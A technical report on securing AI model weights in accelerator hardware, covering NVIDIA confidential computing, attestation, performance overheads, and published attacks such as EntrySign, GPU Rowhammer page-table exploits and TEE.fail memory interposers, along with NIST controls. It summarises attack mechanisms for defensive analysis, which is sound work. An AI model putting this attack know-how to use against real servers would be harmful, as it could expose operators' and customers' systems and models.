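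In confidential computing mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region". Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied this mode on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and report that once a compute engine has accessed the region, it cannot reach any memory outside it. A program that reads the weights therefore can't write them to memory that the host can see. Copy engines, the circuits that move data, encrypt whatever they take out of the region.

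Gu and colleagues scanned the H100 GPU's main register space in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, to test how much of it the host could still read in confidential mode. With the mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value and 80.25 per cent returned an error code. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, and 1,042 locations still returned a value. The scan did not test which registers the host can write.

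NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks or limits some less obvious routes of attack. Servers usually have a small management controller that lets technicians work on a machine remotely, and in this mode the controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health. The mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

The processor's TEE stops the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory directly, so data must pass through a shared area called a bounce buffer. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the data and places it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way. Both ends count the messages, so an attacker who resends an old one causes a decryption error. Gu and colleagues identified 44 keys, which the driver and the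 GPU derive from one shared secret.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software can replace these keys automatically, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, the single-GPU mode of the B200, a Blackwell chip, does not yet support key rotation. Blackwell can use TDISP to avoid the bounce buffer if the host's processor, firmware and drivers support it, but Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA driver notes that describe both Hopper and Blackwell as still using bounce buffers.

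Gu and colleagues found gaps in the encryption. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left bookkeeping data, such as queue positions, readable in shared memory. A hostile host could use this data to follow the GPU's activity, and by changing the queue positions it might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Transfer times also distinguished large transfers (4,096 bytes) from small ones (256 bytes or less). None of these gaps exposed weights or prompts, and the team reported them to NVIDIA.

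Protection for traffic between NVIDIA GPUs depends on the generation. Hopper has a mode that gives eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. NVIDIA left the links between these GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, so anyone who could tap a link could read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts the links for up to eight GPUs.

### Start-up, step by step

Several small processors inside the GPU run NVIDIA's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU, and SEC2 checks signed commands and wipes memory. Gu and colleagues worked out the start-up sequence from driver code, intercepted messages, patents and an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. The table combines their account with NVIDIA's white paper.

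| Step | What happens | What does it | Policy owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator turns on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU resets | Ordinary host software | Cloud operator |
| 2 | Built-in start-up code checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too | Fixed circuit (read-only code) | NVIDIA |
| 3 | The GPU sets up the protected region and hides most registers from the host | Firmware, probably by switching on blocking circuits | NVIDIA |
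| 4 | The hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine and attaches the GPU | Ordinary host software, with the processor's TEE isolating the virtual machine | Operator for the choice of GPU, Intel or AMD for the isolation rules |
| 5 | The driver supplies the GSP's firmware, the FSP checks the first part, and that part checks the rest | Host software inside the TEE delivers it, and firmware checks it | NVIDIA |
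| 6 | The driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive the session keys | Host software inside the TEE, and firmware | NVIDIA for the protocol, customer for the virtual machine that holds the keys |
| 7 | The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a verifier compares it with NVIDIA's published values | Fixed key in the silicon, firmware, and host software inside the TEE | NVIDIA for the expected values, customer for the decision |
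| 8 | The virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, and the customer's programs start | Host software inside the TEE | Customer |
| 9 | When the job ends, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes the protected region before the host can access it | Firmware | NVIDIA |

Fixed circuits hold the chip's identity key and perform the first signature check, but most other steps rely on firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. The host therefore cannot change the firmware during a job.

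NVIDIA is the policy owner for most of the sequence because it decides which firmware to sign. The customer has some choice over which signed version runs, because the GSP's firmware comes with the driver in the virtual machine. Otherwise the customer can only accept or refuse the GPU. That decision also depends on NVIDIA, whose online services provide the expected measurements and the revocation status of certificates. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one.

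The cloud operator has much less influence. It can leave confidential mode off or attach a different GPU, but a customer who checks the attestation report should notice.

### Dependence on the host's processor

Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host's processor, and that the accelerator doesn't control them itself. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, class the H100 as an accelerator-type design and treat the processor's TEE as a separate protection that can work alongside it.

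The two descriptions apply to different attackers. If an intruder controls the hypervisor but not the virtual machine, the GPU's firmware and circuits keep the intruder out of the protected region. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

Protection is much weaker against an intruder inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU, so compromising it also undermines the GPU's protection. The virtual machine's drivers hold the session keys and write entries in the GPU's page tables. An intruder who controlled those drivers could tell the GPU to send out the weights and then decrypt them. The job and much of the policy are in the same virtual machine, with no privilege separation between them.

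Code verification has a similar limit. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its internal firmware, but neither the white paper nor Gu and colleagues describe a check of AI programs against a list approved by the model's owner. The cryptographic checks can confirm that a command came from the virtual machine, but not that the model's owner wanted it. Thiergart and colleagues add that current products have no defence against operations that are harmless alone but leak data in combination. Ascend-CC's approved task lists address this attack.

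The finding therefore matters most when the virtual machine is at risk from a malicious library, a bug in its operating system or a flaw in TDX or SEV. It matters less to a cloud customer whose data already passes through the virtual machine unencrypted. That customer would gain little from a GPU that treated the virtual machine as untrusted, unless the customer's software could also encrypt the data outside the virtual machine, somewhere safer.

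NVIDIA presents the reliance on a processor TEE as part of the design. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe extending the virtual machine's trusted area to include the GPU, so that customers can move existing programs into it with few or no changes. This approach weakens security because everything the program needs in the virtual machine, including a complete operating system kernel, becomes part of the trusted computing base.

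### Physical attacks in scope and out of scope

The threat model in NVIDIA's white paper includes "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens on the PCIe bus or the main-memory wiring, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Only NVIDIA's guide to rented machines excludes physical attacks without that distinction. Thiergart and colleagues also say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is too broad a description of the white paper.

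One excluded attack, according to Gu and colleagues, is opening the chip's package to probe its high-bandwidth memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But they also say that code and data have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works, so a successful probe could presumably read the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) instead describes data in GPU memory as encrypted. Gu and colleagues' account is more credible, because they examined how the protection works, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured its speed and assumed it was secure.

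The difficulty of opening a working GPU is probably enough protection for most customers. It is less reassuring against the adversary in the draft SL5 standard, who could afford to buy chips to practise on.

### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, combines the Rubin GPU with NVIDIA's own Vera host processor. Its main system, the NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. StorageReview reports that the platform's confidential computing covers the processors, the GPUs and the links between them, with encryption on every bus.

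The larger protected area should help with the largest models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights needs 2,000 GB for the weights alone, but eight B200s together have only about 1,460 GB of usable memory. Without compression, the model would not fit inside Blackwell's eight-GPU boundary, but a whole rack should have room for it.

Vera Rubin still relies on a TEE in the host's processor. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative said that the Vera processor's confidential computing makes a rack-wide TEE possible. Thiergart and colleagues' objection to Blackwell therefore probably applies to Rubin as well. The customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD, but NVIDIA now makes the host processor, the GPU and the links, so a serious flaw or a stolen signing key at NVIDIA could affect all three.

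NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to developers of frontier models who want to run them on other companies' infrastructure. "Bare metal" usually means renting a whole server without a hypervisor. If the product works that way, the customer would not need protection from a hypervisor, but would still need it from the server's owner and firmware.

### AMD, Google and the clouds

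AMD makes AI accelerators, but its best-documented role in confidential AI is supplying host processors. Of the four industry designs in the survey by Wang and colleagues, only the H100 is an accelerator. The other three, from Arm, AMD and Intel, are processor features for attaching accelerators to a protected virtual machine. The survey covers designs up to 2025, so it would not include a newer AMD product. It includes Honeycomb, a 2023 research design for AMD GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, Honeycomb analyses each GPU program before loading it.

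The processor features from AMD and Intel would correct one of the IOMMU's weaknesses, because a hostile hypervisor would no longer be the policy owner for a device's access to a virtual machine's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that in Intel's version, a trusted module manages the address translations for this access and the IOMMU enforces them. AMD's version uses a table of devices and their security attributes for the same purpose.

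Google's TPUs seem to lack an equivalent. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post from November 2025 or later, elsiejang1 wrote that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. One blog post is thin evidence, and Google may have added support since. *PipeLLM* lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as providers of confidential virtual machines, but these machines protect work on the host's processor and don't by themselves protect an accelerator.

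Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud companies that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave. Amazon and Google are not on the list, but they may still offer such a service.

Differences between chips matter to companies that use several kinds, because weights copied to several platforms are only as safe as they are on the least secure one. According to the Substack post, Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, each of which has a different security architecture.

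### Measured slowdowns

The newest measurements, from June and July 2026, all come from companies with an interest in confidential computing. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16-bit matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The losses appeared when data moved between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, also from July, claims 98 per cent of unprotected performance.

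Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, give much more detail in figures from June 2026. They ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200s, first with the protection on and then with it off. They measure the slowdown as lost output per second for inference and as extra time per step for training.

| Job | GPUs | Model | Load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned | 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 2.8% to 3.6% |
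| Inference, tuned | 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Inference, tuned | 8 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Inference, tuned | 1 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 1 to 32 requests, 256-token answers | No measurable slowdown |
| Inference, standard software | 1 | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 64 requests | 38.9% |
| Training, 16-bit | 8 | 41 billion weights | Batch size not given | 13% |
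| Training, 8-bit | 8 | 41 billion weights | Batch size not given | 24% |
| Training, mixture of experts | 8 | About 43 billion weights | Batch size not given | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid trace the losses to two sources. One is a delay when the host starts a program on the GPU, because the command has to cross an encrypted channel. Starting a program took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In one test, a small model answered eight requests at a time, and the software made roughly 185 starts to produce each token. This added 2.28 milliseconds to the 4.51 that each token took without protection. Larger batches spread the delay over more requests, and software can nearly remove it by packaging many starts into one.

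The standard software also lost time by waiting for each result to return from the GPU before scheduling more work. Without protection, these two steps overlap. Asad and Grunseid restored the overlap by moving the copying to a separate worker thread, which cut the slowdown on one GPU from more than a third to under 1 per cent. A customer who installs the ordinary version of a program may therefore see a slowdown more than ten times as large as the advertised one.

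The other source of slowdown is encryption on the links between GPUs, which reduced their bandwidth by about 10 to 18 per cent. Batching does not reduce this loss. The resulting slowdown depends on how much of the job is communication, so it is small when generating long answers and larger in training, where GPUs exchange data throughout each step. The paper's headline range for training, 10 to 13 per cent, leaves out the 8-bit run, which slowed by 24 per cent, so Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit training.

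These training overheads are far higher than the Ascend prototype's 0.16 per cent, though the chips, models and protections differ. They were also measured on a single server. Large runs use many servers, and NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between the network card and the GPU's memory, so data has to go through both servers' processors, with extra encryption on the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this added overhead. It could easily exceed the overhead within a server, so it could determine whether a laboratory uses the mode for its largest training runs.

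Protection also slows model loading. In one test, the protected link to the GPU carried 3.5 GB per second, against 51.6 without protection. At those rates, the 140 GB model in the earlier example would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. Another test in the same paper reached about 10 GB per second, which would reduce the loading time to 14 seconds. The delay hardly matters to a service that keeps one model in memory, but it would be a nuisance for one that switches models every few minutes.

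Older benchmarks are a less useful guide to current systems. In 2024, *PipeLLM* described the H100's overhead as low but still proposed a way to hide the delay of encrypted transfers. Hopper's eight-GPU mode did not encrypt the links between GPUs, so its results omit the overhead of link encryption, which Blackwell's software cannot remove. A GPU left in a bad state by earlier work can also distort measurements. Asad and Grunseid first recorded a 16 per cent slowdown on a job whose true slowdown was 2 per cent, and only a reboot cleared the problem.

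### What outsiders cannot verify

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers and some of its attestation tools, so Gu and colleagues could add code to the drivers that recorded which commands and keys the drivers used. The firmware inside the GPU and the user-level part of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, remain closed. Because CUDA moves the customer's weights, prompts and programs to the GPU, the most important traffic is among the hardest to inspect. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, but they describe their account of how it protects each kind of data as "reasoned speculation".

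Even basic facts about the chip's interior are uncertain. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but the company's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted area, but anyone looking for flaws needs to know which firmware to examine. Gu and colleagues also could not say what the 1,042 readable registers do, and they asked NVIDIA to explain why the host still needs them.

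Attestation does not fill these gaps, because all 64 measurements in the GPU's report can match NVIDIA's values even if the approved firmware contains a mistake or a back door. To rule those out, an independent team would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the same measurements. Checking the circuits would be harder, because a customer cannot measure them through attestation.

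Independent tests also cover only part of the product range. Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 at a time because their machine did not support the multi-GPU mode. Their findings may not apply to Blackwell, where driver code suggests that NVIDIA has moved some start-up duties from the FSP to SEC2. Asad and Grunseid tested Blackwell but did not try to break its security, so their results do not show whether its encrypted links keep an attacker out.

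## Attack studies on software, firmware, memory and physical connections

Since early 2025, several teams have successfully attacked layers that AI servers rely on: a processor's microcode, GPU memory, a GPU driver and the connection between a processor and its memory. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so these studies are better evidence of how protection fails than of how often it fails.

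### Microcode with a faulty signature check

Microcode is a set of internal instructions that control how a processor runs programs. Every other protection on the processor depends on sound microcode. AMD can replace its processors' microcode to correct errors. A loader in the processor's read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, checks AMD's signature on each update.

Five Google researchers found a flaw, known as EntrySign, in the check that AMD's microcode loader performs. In a February 2025 security bulletin, AMD warned that an attacker with administrator rights on a server might load malicious microcode, and could then read and alter a confidential virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, a version of AMD's SEV. Cloud operators already have these rights, and SEV is meant to protect virtual machines from the server's administrator.

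Google's explanation, which the security project Openwall (2025) circulated on its mailing list, traces the fault to a function called CMAC. CMAC lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from one of them, but AMD used it to compute a fingerprint of each update. A fingerprint is safe only if nobody can produce a second update that matches it, and CMAC doesn't prevent someone who knows the key from doing so. Each processor must hold the key to run the check, so a key extracted from one chip could endanger every chip that used it. Attackers may not have needed to extract the key, because AMD had used an example key from a published standard, according to TechRadar's *Security flaw means AMD Zen CPUs can be "jailbroken"*.

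Google released demonstration updates for one server processor and one laptop processor. The updates made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time, as an earlier Openwall (2025) post describes. They also marked each number as invalid so that a correctly written program would reject it. A hostile version could omit that mark, and programs that build encryption keys from random numbers would then build predictable keys.

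AMD began sending repaired microcode to computer makers in December 2024, and in April 2025 it added its Zen 5 generation to the list of affected products. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that operating-system updates are not enough and that a complete fix needs a new BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware, from the computer's manufacturer. In a cloud, the operator installs the BIOS, but the customer wanted protection from the operator. AMD therefore also updated the SEV firmware so that a virtual machine can confirm the repair from its attestation report. A model owner can then withhold the decryption key from an unrepaired server. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warned that attackers might restore an older, vulnerable version, since there is a documented way to roll microcode back. The attestation report should help expose this if the customer checks the version.

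EntrySign is evidence both for and against fixed circuits. Everyone treated the microcode as part of the hardware, but it turned out to be replaceable, which supports the worry about updatable code. However, the faulty check was in read-only memory, which holds the most rigid code on the chip, and AMD could repair the check's behaviour only because the processor accepts updates.

### Bit flips in GPU page tables

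GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. If a program opens one row thousands of times between refreshes, cells in the neighbouring rows leak faster and some of their bits change. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

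Rowhammer works even when the system checks every access, because the attacker never accesses the row that changes. The program requests only memory it is allowed to use, so a correct check permits every request.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such attack on a separate GPU, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and in some clouds. The attack caused eight bit flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip). Flips in a model's weights reduced its accuracy by up to 80 per cent. The attack damaged data but gave the attacker no new rights.

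In 2026, three teams used the same effect against page tables, which NVIDIA's GPUs keep in the same memory as users' data. Each entry records a block's location, its access rights, and whether it is in the GPU's memory or the host's. If a flipped bit makes an entry point to another page table, the attacker's program can edit its own memory mappings. The GPU's memory management unit still checks every request, but against rules the attacker has written. In terms of the access matrix, the job has gained write access to the policy.

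All three attacks need only an ordinary program running on the GPU, with no administrator rights and no physical access:

- Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 25 GPUs from two NVIDIA generations, Ampere and Ada, and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable. They averaged 129 flips per bank, about 64 times as many as the 2025 study.
- Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, found more than 1,100 flips on the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. Their attack corrupts the page directory, one level above the page table, so a single flip gives the attacker a whole false table.
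- Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, of which nine were in useful positions. Finding a useful flip took about three hours, but the attack itself then took less than 20 seconds.

GPUBreach went furthest in testing what an attacker could do with the GPU's memory. The attack read a language model's weights from a running inference server. It also recovered another program's secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key was in memory for less than a millisecond. In another test, changing one instruction of NVIDIA's mathematics library in GPU memory reduced the scores of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Their running times changed by less than 7 per cent. Checking the weights for tampering would not have revealed the cause, because the weights were intact.

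Three separate research groups produced the 2026 attacks, so the results are unlikely to depend on one laboratory's equipment. All the successful attacks were on GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. Tom's Hardware reported that cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 resisted them. The accelerators that train the largest models use high-bandwidth memory, and no team has yet published bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU that has it. According to Lin and colleagues, however, NVIDIA's notice indicates that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

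### What error correction does

After the 2025 study, NVIDIA advised owners to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits beside the data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a small block and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, and the circuit then flips a correct bit and reports the error as fixed.

Owners often leave ECC off. It takes up 6.25 per cent of a GDDR6 card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered GDDR6 cards with ECC disabled by default. All three page-table attacks assumed that ECC was off. Turning it on would have stopped the attacks at the flip rates they reached, because two or three flips almost never fell in the same block.

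*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate of bit flips than earlier attacks. GDDR6 chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows. Earlier attacks hid the rows that cause the flips among decoys and used them all equally. GPUThor uses those rows much more than the decoys, and the team worked out when the defence acts so that they could avoid it. With ECC off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best earlier attack caused 758 on the A6000.

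The tests produced 188,584 flips across the four cards. Lin and colleagues infer that NVIDIA's ECC protects 16 bytes at a time, and they counted 387 blocks of that size with two flips and two with three. ECC could therefore have corrected about 99.6 per cent of the flips. This is excellent protection against random faults, but an attacker can search for the remaining 0.4 per cent and use them deliberately.

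The team then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not allow it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gains full control of all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. In four banks of the A6000, the team found 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected.

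Both miscorrected and detected errors were useful to an attacker. After the miscorrection, the GPU kept running normally with a corrupted page table. After a detected error, programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops them all and needs a reset. In 26 of the 94 errors, the team was able to misuse page tables within that time. Preparation took about four days and the final stage less than two minutes. An attacker could also crash the card repeatedly. At roughly one crash an hour and about 20 minutes to restart a cloud server, the owner would lose about five and a half hours a day.

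Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web dates NVIDIA's security notice to 21 August. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, together with IOMMU protection, error monitoring and limits on untrusted programs. The team found no bit flips on the cards it tested with high-bandwidth memory, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. Server GPUs from the A100 onward can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which limits the damage from crashes but not from triple flips.

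### The IOMMU and the GPU driver

A GPU page table can point to the host's memory, so a program that controls its own page tables can request any host address. When the IOMMU was off, GDDRHammer and GeForge could read and write all of the host's memory and so compromise the whole server, but turning it on confined both attacks to the GPU's memory. The IOMMU is often off, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that this is the default BIOS setting.

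The IOMMU stopped these attacks because the host's operating system writes the IOMMU's rules and stores them in the host's memory, where bit flips in the GPU's memory cannot change them. The IOMMU is a poor defence against a hostile host, as earlier examples showed, but in these attacks the GPU was the attacker and the host was the victim, so the policy owner (the host) was separate from the system it controlled (the GPU).

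GPUBreach gained administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver. The GPU and the driver exchange messages through buffers in host memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. Only trusted parts of the GPU, such as its system processor, are supposed to write these messages, so the driver used many of the values in them, including lengths and positions, without checking them. A program that had taken over the GPU's page tables could write false messages, and one false length made the driver overwrite its own data in the operating system's kernel.

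Lin and colleagues inspected the driver manually and found dozens of places where it trusted the GPU in this way. The source code contained some checks, but only as debugging aids that NVIDIA removes from the released version. The attack on the host worked on a wide range of driver versions, up to 580.95.05. It also worked on two other GPUs when the team simulated the bit flips, so any other way of taking over a GPU's page tables would probably work too.

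The team reported all this to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025. They recommend that the driver copy each message to a private area and check every value before using it. The only response they report from NVIDIA is that it might update its Rowhammer notice, which would not repair the driver.

A finer hardware rule might also have helped. An IOMMU allows or blocks access by device and address, and the false messages came from a permitted device and went to a permitted address. If the GPU's system processor and its computing cores had separate requester IDs, the IOMMU could let only the system processor write to the message buffers. Lin and colleagues did not test this, and NVIDIA would have to build the separate IDs into the chip.

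| Attack | Date | Cards with flips | ECC during the attack | Attacker's reach with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | A6000 | Off | Damage to other programs' data |
| GDDRHammer | Spring 2026 | Nearly all A6000s tested | Off | GPU memory |
| GeForge | Spring 2026 | RTX 3060, A6000 | Off | GPU memory |
| GPUBreach | Spring 2026 | A6000 | Off | GPU memory and the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | September 2026 | A6000 | On | GPU memory and the host |
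| GPUThor, double flip | September 2026 | A6000 | On | GPU memory, for about 10 milliseconds |

None of the teams tested these attacks against NVIDIA's confidential mode, in which customers never share a GPU. Hostile code inside the customer's own job would still be a risk, whether it came from a software library or was written by an AI system.

### Tapping the memory connection

In 2025, three studies showed that a TEE's encryption of main memory gives less protection than customers might expect. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

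Intel summarises the two earlier studies. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only reads the traffic on the memory connection. Because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, an attacker who knows what some of the data must be can compile a dictionary of scrambled values and their meanings. Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which interferes with the connection so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. This let them read and write memory protected by SGX, Intel's older TEE. Both attacks worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory and could expose the keys the processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

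The third study, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes it as an extension of WireTap to DDR5, the current type of server memory, on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Earlier estimates for the equipment needed for such an attack were about $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail team built theirs for less than $1,000. It also quotes the team as saying they extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, "including in some cases secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status".

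The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system's kernel. These conditions are hard for an outsider to meet, but not for a dishonest cloud operator, who owns the machine and its system software.

An attacker who steals an attestation key from a tapped machine can sign a report that the approved code is running in a TEE when it is running on another, unprotected computer. The signature is valid, so the report passes the model owner's verification. If the owner then releases the key to the weights, the attacker can read them. The owner's main protection is that the chip maker can revoke the stolen attestation key, but someone must first notice the theft.

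Schneier on Security quotes a report that lists NVIDIA's confidential mode among the protections that TEE.fail defeats. This is plausible even if nobody tapped a GPU, because the mode depends on a TEE in the host's processor, and a false attestation from that processor would remove half of the assurance. NVIDIA's white paper covers taps on main memory, but Intel excludes interposer attacks from its protection. A customer who read only NVIDIA's document could reasonably believe they were protected against a threat that Intel excludes.

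An update cannot easily fix this because the encryption runs in the processor's circuits. Encrypting the same data differently each time would probably require new chips. Until those chips are available, customers have to rely on locks, guards and cameras, which the operator usually controls.

### Which failures non-malleable enforcement would have stopped

The attacks fall into five kinds of failure, and some belong to more than one.

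| Kind of failure | Examples | Would non-malleable enforcement have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad checking logic | AMD's microcode loader, NVIDIA's driver, the Rowhammer defence in GDDR6 chips | No, because a check that nobody can alter keeps its mistakes |
| Alterable policy storage | GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach, GPUThor | Yes, if it covered the memory that holds the page tables |
| Alterable firmware | EntrySign | Yes, but only with a correct signature check or no updates at all |
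| Leaked keys | TEE.fail, WireTap, Battering RAM | No |
| Excluded threats | The same three physical attacks | No |

The page-table attacks are the strongest argument for the property. The GPU's checking circuit was not attacked and worked correctly throughout, but it enforced the wrong rules because it read them from ordinary memory that the controlled program could disturb. Arm's granule table and the table in RISC-V's SmMTT proposal are also in main memory, so they would need the same protection from bit flips, though nobody in these studies attacked them. PMP's entries are in registers inside the processor core, where Rowhammer has no effect.

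Moving a GPU's page tables onto the chip would be practical only for large pages. A 48 GB card needs about 24,600 entries to map all its memory in 2 MB pages. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.4 MB, which could fit in on-chip memory if few programs shared the card. With 4 KB pages, the same map takes about 100 MB. Alternatively, the tables could stay where they are, with a cryptographic code attached to each entry so that the GPU refuses any entry whose bits have changed. Lin and colleagues recommend such codes in the GPUBreach paper and say the codes would stop the attack completely. They also suggest that the driver keep page tables away from users' data. NVIDIA could do that on existing cards, but the protection would depend on the driver.

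Even an unalterable policy would not have prevented the first GPU attack, in which bit flips damaged a model's weights. The attacker gained no access rights, so no access rule was involved. Only a check on the data itself would detect the change.

The firmware case is hard to classify. AMD's processor lacked the non-malleable property, because an administrator could replace its microcode. But AMD had tried to provide that property with a signature check in read-only memory, and the design of the check was flawed. Asking for fixed enforcement would not have helped AMD, but an outside review of the signature scheme before manufacture might have.

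Several of these attacks had to defeat two barriers. GPUBreach took over the host by exploiting the flaw in page-table storage and then the flaw in the driver, so fixing either one would have blocked that route. GDDRHammer and GeForge failed at the second barrier whenever the IOMMU was on. A customer who can't replace the GPU can at least turn on the IOMMU and ECC. A GPUThor attacker then needs a triple flip to reach the host, and the team found only one across four banks of the A6000 after hammering each bank for a day or more.

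## Security standards adapted to AI systems

A laboratory that wants more protection than current chips provide has to tell its suppliers exactly what it requires, and it can take much of the wording from security standards. Most of these standards cover computer systems in general, so someone has to work out what each requirement means for an accelerator that holds model weights.

### Seven general controls

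The usual starting point is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards institute. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, federal procurement rules require contractors to implement it. A control is a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which commands need two people's approval. Some controls have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets, so AC-3(2) is an enhancement of AC-3. NIST also publishes Low, Moderate and High baselines, which are lists of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm.

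Seven controls bear directly on who may reach an accelerator's memory. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not NIST's own.

| Control | In plain words | Example on an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system allows only the access that somebody has approved | A job cannot read another job's memory |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | The system controls where information may travel | Weights may go from storage to the accelerator but not to the internet |
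| AC-5, separation of duties | Different people hold the powers that would be dangerous together | Whoever approves chip programs does not also manage the logs |
| AC-6, least privilege | Each person and program gets only the rights its work needs | Inference code can read the weights but not write them |
| AC-25, reference monitor | The access check resists tampering, always runs, and is small enough to analyse and test completely | A small circuit compares every address with a fixed range |
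| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | Hardware keeps named security domains apart and enforces the policy between them | Circuits keep the host out of the accelerator's memory |
| SC-51, hardware-based protection | Hardware blocks changes to named firmware until authorised people switch the block off by hand | A technician must be at the server to update the accelerator |

Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, a software supplier's summary, describes both AC-3 and AC-4 as enforcing "approved authorizations", but the two differ in a way that matters for the confinement problem. AC-3 lets a training job read the weights because the job has permission to. AC-4 should then stop the job from sending them elsewhere.

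AC-25 restates Anderson's 1972 reference monitor concept almost unchanged. It lets the organisation choose which access policies the monitor enforces, and a software monitor would satisfy it.

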